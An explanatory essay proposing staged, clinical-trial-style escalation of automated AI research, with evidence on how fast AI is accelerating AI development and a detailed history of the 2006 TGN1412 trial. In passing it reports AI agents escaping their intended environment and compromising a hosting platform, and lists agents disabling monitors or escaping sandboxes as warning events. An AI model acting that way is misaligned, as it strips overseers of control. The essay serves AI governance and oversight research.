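# Staged escalation of automated AI research on the model of early-phase clinical trials

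## What is an early-phase drug trial, and why run AI research like one?

An early-phase drug trial is the first test of a new medicine in people. Doctors give a very small dose to a few volunteers, wait, look at the results, and only then decide whether the next volunteers should get more. Staged escalation of automated AI research would apply the same procedure to the amount of AI research that a company lets AI systems do on their own.

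Such a procedure would govern a decision that companies already face about how much more AI development to hand over to AI systems, when, and on what evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems". By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. How much this speeds up research is harder to determine, and lines of code are a poor measure of it.

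The people closest to that decision sound uncomfortable with how they make it now. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers intend.) That summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and the company had paused parts of its frontier development (work on its most capable models). More than 1,300 employees of the US frontier companies also signed an open letter, according to Fist and Khan at the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter asks the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of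 automated AI development".

A pause is one such tool, but it is crude because it can only be on or off. Drug developers have decades of practice with the options between stopping completely and proceeding without limits.

### The order of a first-in-human trial

Researchers first test the drug in animals to find the highest dose that does no visible harm, then choose a human starting dose well below it. Before anyone takes the drug, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) writes a protocol that sets the starting dose, the planned increases, the maximum exposure and the conditions for stopping.

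*Early Phase Trials* (Bende and Németh, 2022), a training text that draws on European Medicines Agency guidance, describes how dosing then proceeds. Suppose the protocol plans six groups of eight healthy volunteers, with doses starting at 1 mg and ending at 40 mg. On the first morning, one volunteer takes 1 mg. This volunteer is a sentinel, one of the first one or two people given a new dose, whom staff observe before giving it to anyone else. If a day passes without trouble, the other seven take their 1 mg. The eight make up a cohort, the small group that receives the same dose at one step. A step is one planned increase in dose, after which the dose stays fixed until the next decision.

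Staff then watch for harms during a fixed period, the observation window. They take blood samples, record heart activity and ask people how they feel, partly to catch effects that the animal data did not suggest. When the window closes, reviewers meet to examine the safety findings, along with measurements of how the body processes the drug and of the drug's effects on the body. If they agree to continue, the next cohort gets 2 mg, and again one person goes first.

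The protocol also contains stopping rules, which are conditions set in advance for halting exposure or escalation. Bende and Németh call for separate rules for one volunteer, for a cohort and for the whole trial. In healthy volunteers, one serious adverse reaction is enough to trigger a stop. Writing the rules early matters because a team near the end of its trial has a strong incentive to explain away a bad liver test. Some trials add a data monitoring board, a committee independent of the sponsor that reviews safety data during the trial and can advise stopping. A regulator can also put a trial on hold.

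Stopping is a normal outcome of a drug trial, and an escalation of AI research must also be able to end in a stop if it is to work as a trial. Bende and Németh cite an industry analysis of 7,455 drug programmes between 2006 and 2015, in which 63% got through phase I (the formal name for this stage) and under 10% reached approval.

Phase I trials can miss serious harms because they usually enrol only 20 to 100 people. If a drug seriously harms a fraction p of the people who take it, the chance that n people all escape harm is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So a trial in which none of 100 people is seriously harmed is still compatible with a drug that seriously harms about 3 in every 100, and the same result in a cohort of eight is compatible with one that harms nearly a third. Small early trials are good at finding common harms that appear quickly, but detecting rare harms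 usually requires the larger trials that follow.

Two distinctions within phase I matter for the comparison with AI. The first is between single and repeated doses. In a single ascending dose study, each volunteer takes the drug once, and later cohorts take more. In a multiple ascending dose study, each volunteer takes it repeatedly, perhaps daily for two weeks. The drug can then build up in the body, so a dose that is harmless once may be harmful when repeated.

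Trials also differ in whether they enroll healthy volunteers or cancer patients. A healthy volunteer gets no medical benefit from the drug, so doctors tolerate very little harm. Many cancer drugs are toxic at any dose that works, and patients in these trials have often run out of other treatments, so doctors accept some toxicity and have to decide how much. They count dose-limiting events (clinicians say dose-limiting toxicities), which are harms defined beforehand as serious enough to count against raising the dose. The design in *Precision Dose-Finding Design for Phase I Oncology Trials by Integrating Pharmacology Data* (2025) has typical safeguards: the first cohort gets the lowest dose, escalation never skips a level, and the trial ends if no dose looks safe.

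AI research seems to call for at least the healthy-volunteer standard, because it could harm bystanders who never consented to the risk. A company that expects its systems to cure diseases will be drawn to the cancer standard, but cancer patients consent to the risk of harm and might themselves benefit. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, points out that drug development has little or no history of harming people other than the patient, whereas there is strong reason to suspect that AI could seriously harm bystanders.

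### What the company would be escalating

Automated AI research is AI research and engineering done partly or wholly by AI systems. It ranges from an assistant fixing a bug to a system running a whole laboratory. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) choose not to separate AI that augments researchers from AI that replaces them, because real workflows mix the two. That choice is reasonable for a survey, but an escalation plan must specify what is being increased.

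One workable way to draw the line is by who makes the choices. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, which goes far beyond fixing bugs, but they still relied on people to choose the problem and write the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

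Recursive self-improvement is such a loop, in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which then does the same. *ReSI* (2026), a paper on automated safety training, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between a system that modifies itself, a system that improves within a fixed algorithm, and a recursively self-improving one, where each version is better than the last at optimizing the versions after it. Anthropic says that it has not reached recursive self-improvement and that reaching it is not inevitable.

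In practice, the line between automated AI research and recursive self-improvement is blurry. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline counts, and what happens if the agent also runs the experiments and selects the best results. By the definitions above, both are automated AI research. Neither is recursive self-improvement as long as people decide what to build next and whether to train it, though the second leaves them less to decide. The American think tank FAI, in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), expects automation to arrive without any single recognizable event and almost entirely out of public view. A company that wanted to automate its research in steps would therefore have to create those steps, as a pharmacist measures out doses of a drug.

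Participants in the Georgetown workshop affirmed the worries that people will understand and control less of AI research as AI systems do more of it, and that if progress speeds up, people will have less time to notice a problem and intervene. They disagreed widely about whether progress will accelerate or level off, and Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance. A drug sponsor with animal data but no human data is in roughly the same position, and phase I trials are designed for that situation.

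No published source applies the clinical vocabulary to AI research, so some of the mapping here is invented. In a trial, the dose is the amount of drug given. Its natural counterpart is the amount of research autonomy, compute and access that people give to AI systems. One step up in dose might let agents launch training runs up to a certain size without sign-off. The sentinel would be the first project or two to run under the new permission, and the cohort would be the handful of projects admitted next. A dose-limiting event might be an agent disabling a monitor or escaping its sandbox. Repeated dosing also has a counterpart, because leaving a permission in place for a month while agents build on each other's code is a different exposure from granting it for one bounded task.

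AI companies already use a similar idea, the capability threshold, which is a level of AI ability or acceleration at which a company's policy requires specified safeguards or reports. A threshold for acceleration needs an acceleration factor, which is how many times faster AI capabilities are improving than they did in a specified earlier period.

### What earlier comparisons borrowed

People have compared AI oversight with drug regulation for years, nearly always with release to the public in mind. At a congressional hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a regime like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to evaluate large-scale deployment of AI. Later that year, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) developed the idea, using a literature review and interviews with 20 experts. Based on the FDA's process for Class III medical devices,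 the riskiest category, it recommends requiring approval before general-purpose models such as GPT-4 reach the market, with the burden of proof on the developer. It also acknowledges that the FDA mostly judges products in narrow contexts, which general-purpose models don't have. AI Now Institute (2024) likewise argued that approval works best for a particular application, because nobody can list a general model's possible harms beforehand.

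Carpenter and Ezell (2024) give the most careful treatment of the comparison in *An FDA for AI*, where they complain that it had so far relied on "vague metaphors". They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test before it goes further, and uses the test data to decide whether it may. Such a regime needs a clearly defined product, but fine-tuning can turn one model into another. It also needs known harms. Doctors know where to look for drug-induced liver damage after decades of study, but AI has no comparable catalogue of harms. Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude from these problems that approval could never work, and *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for considering it seriously.

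The idea still has supporters, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who called for FDA-style approval of AI in October 2026 (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). According to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Hinton wants companies to prove to a regulator that a product is safe before they release it. He also thinks that recursive self-improvement is already beginning, according to the same article.

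If Hinton is right about the second point, a gate at release comes late. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for AI research before the public gets them, and Fist and Khan put the delay at weeks to months. By release day, a model may already have done much of the work on its successor. Drug regulation avoids this problem. In the United States, a drug needs Investigational New Drug status while it is still under study, so the regulator is involved long before any sale. Carpenter and Ezell observe that an unreleased AI model, unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, can still do harm because thieves can steal it. They therefore ask whether some development activities should need approval before any deployment.

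A few proposals do cover AI research inside companies. Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, finds it more practical to require companies to evaluate internal models before using them to develop successors than to ban recursive self-improvement, but wonders who would set the criteria. Fist and Khan would specify which automated research activities pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and shift resources elsewhere if pacing ever became necessary. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests a speed limit, under which a company works out how fast it can advance safely and commits to going no faster. The commitment lapses if keeping it would put the company behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Companies would understandably want that exception, but an ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve a drug trial whose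 limits lapsed when a rival got ahead.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a protocol that applies phase I methods to AI research itself. The nearest precedent is the physician's essay, which compares the stages of drug development with those of an AI model and finds no AI equivalent of clinical phases 1 to 3. The essay proposes trials large enough to support statistics. If about 3,000 independent teams tried to draw a dangerous capability out of a model and all of them failed, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such teams would succeed. These trials would test whether outsiders can misuse a model, but they would not settle how much research the model should do for its maker.

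The case for filling that gap is that small exposures reveal harms while people can still contain them. But the comparison with drug trials may not fully hold, because a drug does not make its own next dose stronger. Going from 2 mg to 4 mg gives a patient twice as much of the same substance. If a company lets agents do AI research for a week, they may produce a better AI researcher, and renewing the same permission would then create a larger exposure than the one the review meeting approved.

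## How much AI research is automated now, and how fast is it speeding up?

If a week of AI research can give a company an AI system that is better at research, whoever plans the increases in automation needs to know how much of the research AI systems already do and how much faster AI improves because of it. Companies now publish a good deal about how much of their research is automated. The speedup, called the acceleration factor, is much harder to estimate.

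### What the companies count

The 80% figure for merged code covers lines that reached production at Anthropic and that the company could trace to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run code itself. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. But Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, argues in METR's *Notes* that under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make each researcher more than twice as productive.

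Anthropic also gives every new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. On this test, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against reading the 52x as a speedup of AI development, because the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code had. The test can be used to compare models with each other, or a model with a person, on the same code.

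In the project on weak supervisors, agents far outdid two human researchers, but they also had roughly ten times as long. The agents worked for 800 cumulative hours, while the two people worked for a week, or perhaps 80 hours between them. The agents used about $18,000 of compute. That is still cheap, at around $22 an hour, which is a large part of why a company would want more of them.

People keep their clearest advantage in choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had chosen badly and taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. It preferred the best model's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On another 127 moments, where the person's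 choice was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that people can give a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take a skilled researcher several days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, OpenAI was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. That is 24.8 hours of agent run time, including subagents, for each eight-hour human day (eWeek, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that run time doesn't measure discoveries or productivity. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress presumably still adds a full workday to the count.

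Researchers also use agents unevenly, which an average doesn't show. OpenAI's median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on them in August, according to Fortune (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, using OpenAI's later figures, that top users were spending up to $23,000 a day by November. The agents' performance was just as uneven. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). A single percentage for "AI research" would therefore combine work that agents mostly handle with work that they mostly fail.

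Anthropic has since published a graph that comes closer to the right measure. It shows how the company's research and engineering tasks divide between levels of automation over time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates the graph and estimates that an AI that a company would rather have than all its human researchers will arrive in late 2027. This estimate assumes that a recent trend will continue unchanged, and any errors in how Anthropic sorts its tasks would affect it too.

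### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these numbers is an acceleration factor. The best public estimate of one comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

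Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the evidence is a single index, AECI, which is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of which models go into the fit. The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally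 well.

Adding other developers' models to the analysis lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the true figure were 1.4, reviewers whose protocol used 1.9 would badly misjudge how much had changed between two meetings.

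A one-time jump could also look like a lasting acceleration. On public models alone, one can argue that Claude Mythos was a single large step and that the pace was the same before and after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the unreleased models make this argument hard to defend, and that including the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. There could also have been both a jump and an acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the points quite well.

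METR guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025 (one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest), but is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert the 80% estimate into a 1.7-times speedup due to AI, which is consistent with taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74).

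A new training method can nearly double the pace of progress with little help from AI labour. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best score across all developers began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code then. METR's baseline begins at about the time of that earlier speedup.

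Most of METR's reasons for the 80% are not public. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic says this information could speed up other developers, which is plausible, but a company that disliked the evidence would give the same reason. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

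The assessment also shows some of what the public misses between such visits. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

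### What OpenAI's pretraining loss adds

Later in November, OpenAI reported a different kind of number. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To measure how well it has learned, researchers take text the model has never seen and record the probability p it gives to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average of −log p, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. Lower values of both are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

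*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this measure for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes that developers adopt it for comparisons and shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year.

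This does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) stresses this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. The omission is large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

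The capability indices also show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The hypothesis comes from a note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

The break itself may also have a mundane explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in about March 2026, and then got the benefit of two years of ordinary human research at once. That timing matches the break. If this is right, the steep line reflects a backlog of research and should flatten once that backlog is used up. The data cover only 13 models over four years, so each line is based on few points,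 and the next few models should help settle the question.

### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold speedup of labour

METR's estimate of a doubling is much smaller than the 52x on Anthropic's training test, but it refers to the overall pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled that pace, it must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two, because progress also depends on other things. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

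The calculation treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates, c and a, add. Progress used to run at c + a and now runs at 2(c + a). If c has not changed, the whole speedup must come from algorithms, which now improve at c + 2a, or 2 + c/a times their old rate. That is 3 times if compute and algorithms used to contribute equally, and 2.5 times if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share in it.

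Next, algorithmic progress needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally and uses a Cobb–Douglas function, in which progress is proportional to √(labour × experiment compute). If experiment compute stays on its old path, doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.

Finally, ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up faster. Hiring compensated for this at the old pace but cannot at the new one, so AI has to provide an ever larger boost to keep progress at double speed. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that after several months the boost needed is about 10x. A boost of that size means each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. This is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers, since a team of ten does not do ten times the work of one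 person.

The first two steps are easy to rerun with other inputs:

| Inputs | Algorithms must improve | Labour must speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2–3x as fast | 4–9x |
| Overall progress 1.4x instead of 2x | 1.6–1.8x as fast | 2.6–3.2x |
| Labour matters more (exponent 0.7 instead of 0.5) | 2–3x as fast | 2.7–4.8x |
| Labour matters less (exponent 0.3) | 2–3x as fast | 10–39x |

The estimate therefore depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows well. If ideas are not getting harder to find, the last step no longer applies and the estimate stays at 4–9x. The whole argument also assumes that METR's attribution is correct. If the extra progress came from hiring, or from a training method that happened to work well, the labour speedup due to AI could be much smaller.

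The Cobb–Douglas form assumes that labour can substitute for compute without limit. If every idea instead needed a fixed amount of experimental compute, more labour would soon stop helping, and no speedup of researchers could double progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the observed doubling rules out the strong versions of this view, but that compute could still become the constraint a little later. That seems right, provided that AI labour caused most of the doubling.

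### Why the true speedup may be smaller

Cotra notes that 10x is surprisingly close to the speedup of about 12x that Anthropic's staff reported. That agreement should carry little weight, because the 12x is an average from informal polls in which people voted with emoji on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. An earlier, more careful survey of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026 found a median speedup of 4x with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

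Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a 4x gain as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI systems and losing them but having technical staff who fit four hours of work into every hour. Redwood thought this very unlikely. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey on model use gave little evidence about the overall risk level, because of the sample size, the framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

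Benchmarks are objective, but they favour tasks that a computer can grade. METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the test-passing code that AI agents had written for one standard benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. By extrapolation, the best models in September 2026 complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies tasks of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. When the same models are compared on both sides, the benchmark-based task lengths are still 33 and 41 times as long.

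Critics replied that the index may be the wrong basis for the extrapolation, that some real tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead. The last claim is hard to test because Anthropic has not published comparable data. Naam's figures also conflict less with OpenAI's 46% than they appear to, because an agent can finish nearly half of its multi-hour tasks and still fail one in five short ones. The failures on short tasks matter more when deciding whether to leave agents unattended.

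People and hardware also limit the speedup. Anthropic has found that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and cites Amdahl's law. Under this law, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest does not, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose AI makes 80% of a research project 12 times faster, while the other 20% is waiting for training runs and checking results. The project then goes 3.75 times faster, and it could never go more than 5 times faster, however fast the agents became. Companies can raise that limit by automating review too, but then they lose some of the human checking that a staged protocol would rely on. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

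### How soon each number arrives

Agent hours, spending, merged code and counts of experiments all come from company logs, so a review meeting could have them every month. OpenAI released such figures in September and again in November, in an update called *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". These figures describe the dose much better than its effect. Pretraining loss is available less often, once for each new base model, but it is available early, and Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining.

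METR can estimate the acceleration factor only well after a change in pace, because it needs several models from before and after the change to distinguish a faster trend from a single model that happened to score well. In November 2026 it reported a change that it dates to October 2025. A company that raised its agents' permissions every month could do so twelve times before this kind of evidence showed the effect of the first increase.

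Other quantities have no good measurement. The ideal test of productivity would compare researchers working with and without AI, but METR (2026) considers such an experiment very difficult to run accurately and relies instead on self-reports, which it distrusts. METR's public assessment has no separate figures for the stages of model training. Since Anthropic dropped the check on its compute, outsiders do not know whether its safety research is speeding up along with the rest of its research. If it is not, each increase in speed leaves the people who look for harms further behind the systems they are supposed to monitor.

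## What is the dose, and how low should it start?

To automate its AI research in steps, a company would first have to choose how large the first step should be and what unit to measure it in. Drug developers measure doses in milligrams and have two ways of choosing the first one. They can scale down from the highest dose that did animals no visible harm, or work up from the lowest dose that should have any effect in a person. In March 2006, six men in London nearly died after being given an antibody called TGN1412. Their dose came from the animal method and was 30 to 100 times what the other method would have given.

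### Scaling down from animals

FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) describes how to set a first human dose from animal results. Toxicologists first find the no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose that does not significantly increase harms compared with a control group. They then convert it to a human equivalent dose, usually by body surface area, which means dividing the dose in milligrams per kilogram by 12.3 for a mouse, 6.2 for a rat or 3.1 for most monkeys. If they have results from several species and cannot tell which is most relevant, they use the lowest human equivalent dose. Finally, they divide by a safety factor, normally 10, because people may be more sensitive than the animals and some harms, such as headaches, are hard to detect in animals.

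The monkey NOAEL for TGN1412 was 50 mg/kg. In slides on the European Medicines Agency's website, Sims divides this by 3.1 to get a human equivalent dose of about 16 mg/kg, then by a safety factor of 10 to get 1.6 mg/kg. According to the slides, the trial used a factor of 160, which gave 0.1 mg/kg, or one five-hundredth of the dose the monkeys had tolerated.

This was very cautious by the standards of the method. The FDA's default rules would have allowed an even higher dose, because they scale large proteins injected into the blood, such as antibodies, by weight and not by surface area. The human equivalent dose would then have been the full 50 mg/kg, and the default starting limit 5 mg/kg. The FDA does advise a larger safety factor for drugs with novel targets. It also notes that antibodies can do harm when their intended effect is too strong. In such cases, the dose at which the drug starts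 to work may be a better warning than the NOAEL.

### Working up from the first effect

The other method starts from that active dose. The minimal anticipated biological effect level (MABEL) is the lowest dose researchers expect to have any biological effect in a person, good or bad. To estimate it, they measure how tightly the drug binds to its target and what concentration makes human cells respond, then work out which dose would produce that concentration in the body.

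Sims does this for TGN1412 in two ways. One uses the concentration at which the antibody's mouse-derived parent made human T cells multiply in a dish, about 0.1 micrograms per millilitre. A 70 kg person has roughly 2.5 litres of plasma, so reaching that concentration takes about 0.25 mg, or 0.0036 mg/kg. Sims gives about 0.003 mg/kg but cautions that nobody knew how the parent's potency compared with TGN1412's.

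The other way to choose a starting dose is to calculate what fraction of the drug's receptors it would fill. At concentration C, a drug fills a fraction C/(C + K) of its receptors, where K is the concentration that fills half of them. The toxicologist Jacobson-Kram gives K as about 2 nanomolar and estimates that the men's starting dose, 0.1 mg/kg, would produce a concentration of about 16 nanomolar. That dose would therefore have filled 16/18 of the receptors, or about 89%, though later laboratory measurements gave lower figures of roughly 45% to 80%. Filling only 10% takes 0.22 nanomolar, which corresponds to a dose of 0.0014 mg/kg, close to the 0.001 mg/kg that Sims gives.

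TeGenero, the antibody's developer, would have needed a safety factor of between 5,000 and 16,000 to get from 16 mg/kg down to this range. Reaching a dose that low takes a different kind of measurement, because nobody picks a factor that large as a margin for caution.

### The trial of 13 March 2006

T cells, the white blood cells that TGN1412 targeted, normally need signals through both their main receptor and a second receptor, CD28, to become active. TGN1412 could activate them through CD28 alone. In rodents, low doses of antibodies that work this way mostly activated regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system, so TeGenero hoped to treat autoimmune diseases and leukaemia. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) describes studies in which monkeys tolerated repeated doses of up to 50 mg/kg. The monkeys stayed well, though their levels of some cytokines, the proteins that immune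 cells use to signal to each other, rose moderately.

TeGenero knew that a sudden flood of cytokines was possible. According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), an immunologist told the ethics committee in a letter on company notepaper that the risk was low but not zero. Neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned how the trial staff would deal with it.

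Staff of the contractor Parexel began infusing eight healthy men at eight in the morning, ten minutes apart. Six got 7 to 9 mg of the antibody each and two got salt water. By nine, all six had received the drug. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the hospital doctors who later took over the men's care, describes what followed. Headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, so waiting even two hours after the first man would probably have spared the others. Back pain, shivering, vomiting and diarrhoea came next. After about four hours, all six men's blood pressure fell, and their temperatures then rose to around 40°C.

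The median level of one cytokine, TNF-α, had risen from 2.8 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre within an hour. The protocol sent blood samples to an outside laboratory, so staff did not have the results while the men were getting worse. After twelve hours one man needed a ventilator, and four hours later doctors moved the other five to intensive care too. All six had fluid in their lungs, failing kidneys and disordered clotting, and all needed a form of dialysis. They spent 4 to 21 days in intensive care. All survived, but the worst affected had dead tissue on his fingers and toes. *Duff reports on clinical trial safety* (Wilkinson, 2006) mentions amputations.

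The British government set up an Expert Scientific Group under the immunologist Gordon Duff. It made 22 recommendations (Day, 2006, *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*). Regulators had already found no contamination in the batch and no error in how staff gave it. The group found no evidence of any cause other than an "on target" effect, meaning that the antibody did what it was designed to do, but far too strongly (Science|Business, *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe*). The group's interim report also advised developers to look beyond animal no-effect levels when calculating a first dose (Pincock, *Phase I trials need improvement*).

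### Why the monkeys stayed well

*Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports that the part of the CD28 receptor outside the cell was identical to the human version in all 25 monkeys tested. For that part of the receptor, this rules out the early suspicion that monkey CD28 differs slightly from human CD28. TGN1412 also bound to monkey T cells about as well as to human ones, but the monkey cells did not produce the calcium signal that accompanies activation.

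The later explanation concerns effector memory T cells, which remain from past immune responses and can react quickly. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review, attributes the failure to differences between humans and monkeys in how CD28 is distributed on these cells. *Self-Recognition Sensitizes Mouse and Human Regulatory T Cells* (Langenhorst, Tabares and colleagues, 2018) reports that, in human cell cultures, effector memory cells released the maximum amount of inflammatory cytokines at concentrations matching the 2006 dose. Tests in laboratory rodents also missed the danger, because animals raised in clean conditions have few such cells. This explanation may be incomplete, since *Living in LALA land?* argues that researchers underestimated the role of receptors for the end of the antibody that does not bind CD28.

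Ordinary tests on human blood also failed to predict the reaction. T cells in tissue get faint stimulation from contact with their neighbours, but lose it when they circulate in the blood. Researchers can restore it by keeping blood cells crowded together for two days, after which the cells respond to TGN1412. Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* reports that in the Duff group's earlier laboratory work, TGN1412 set off a cytokine storm in human cells only when the test involved a fixed surface, as in the body's organs.

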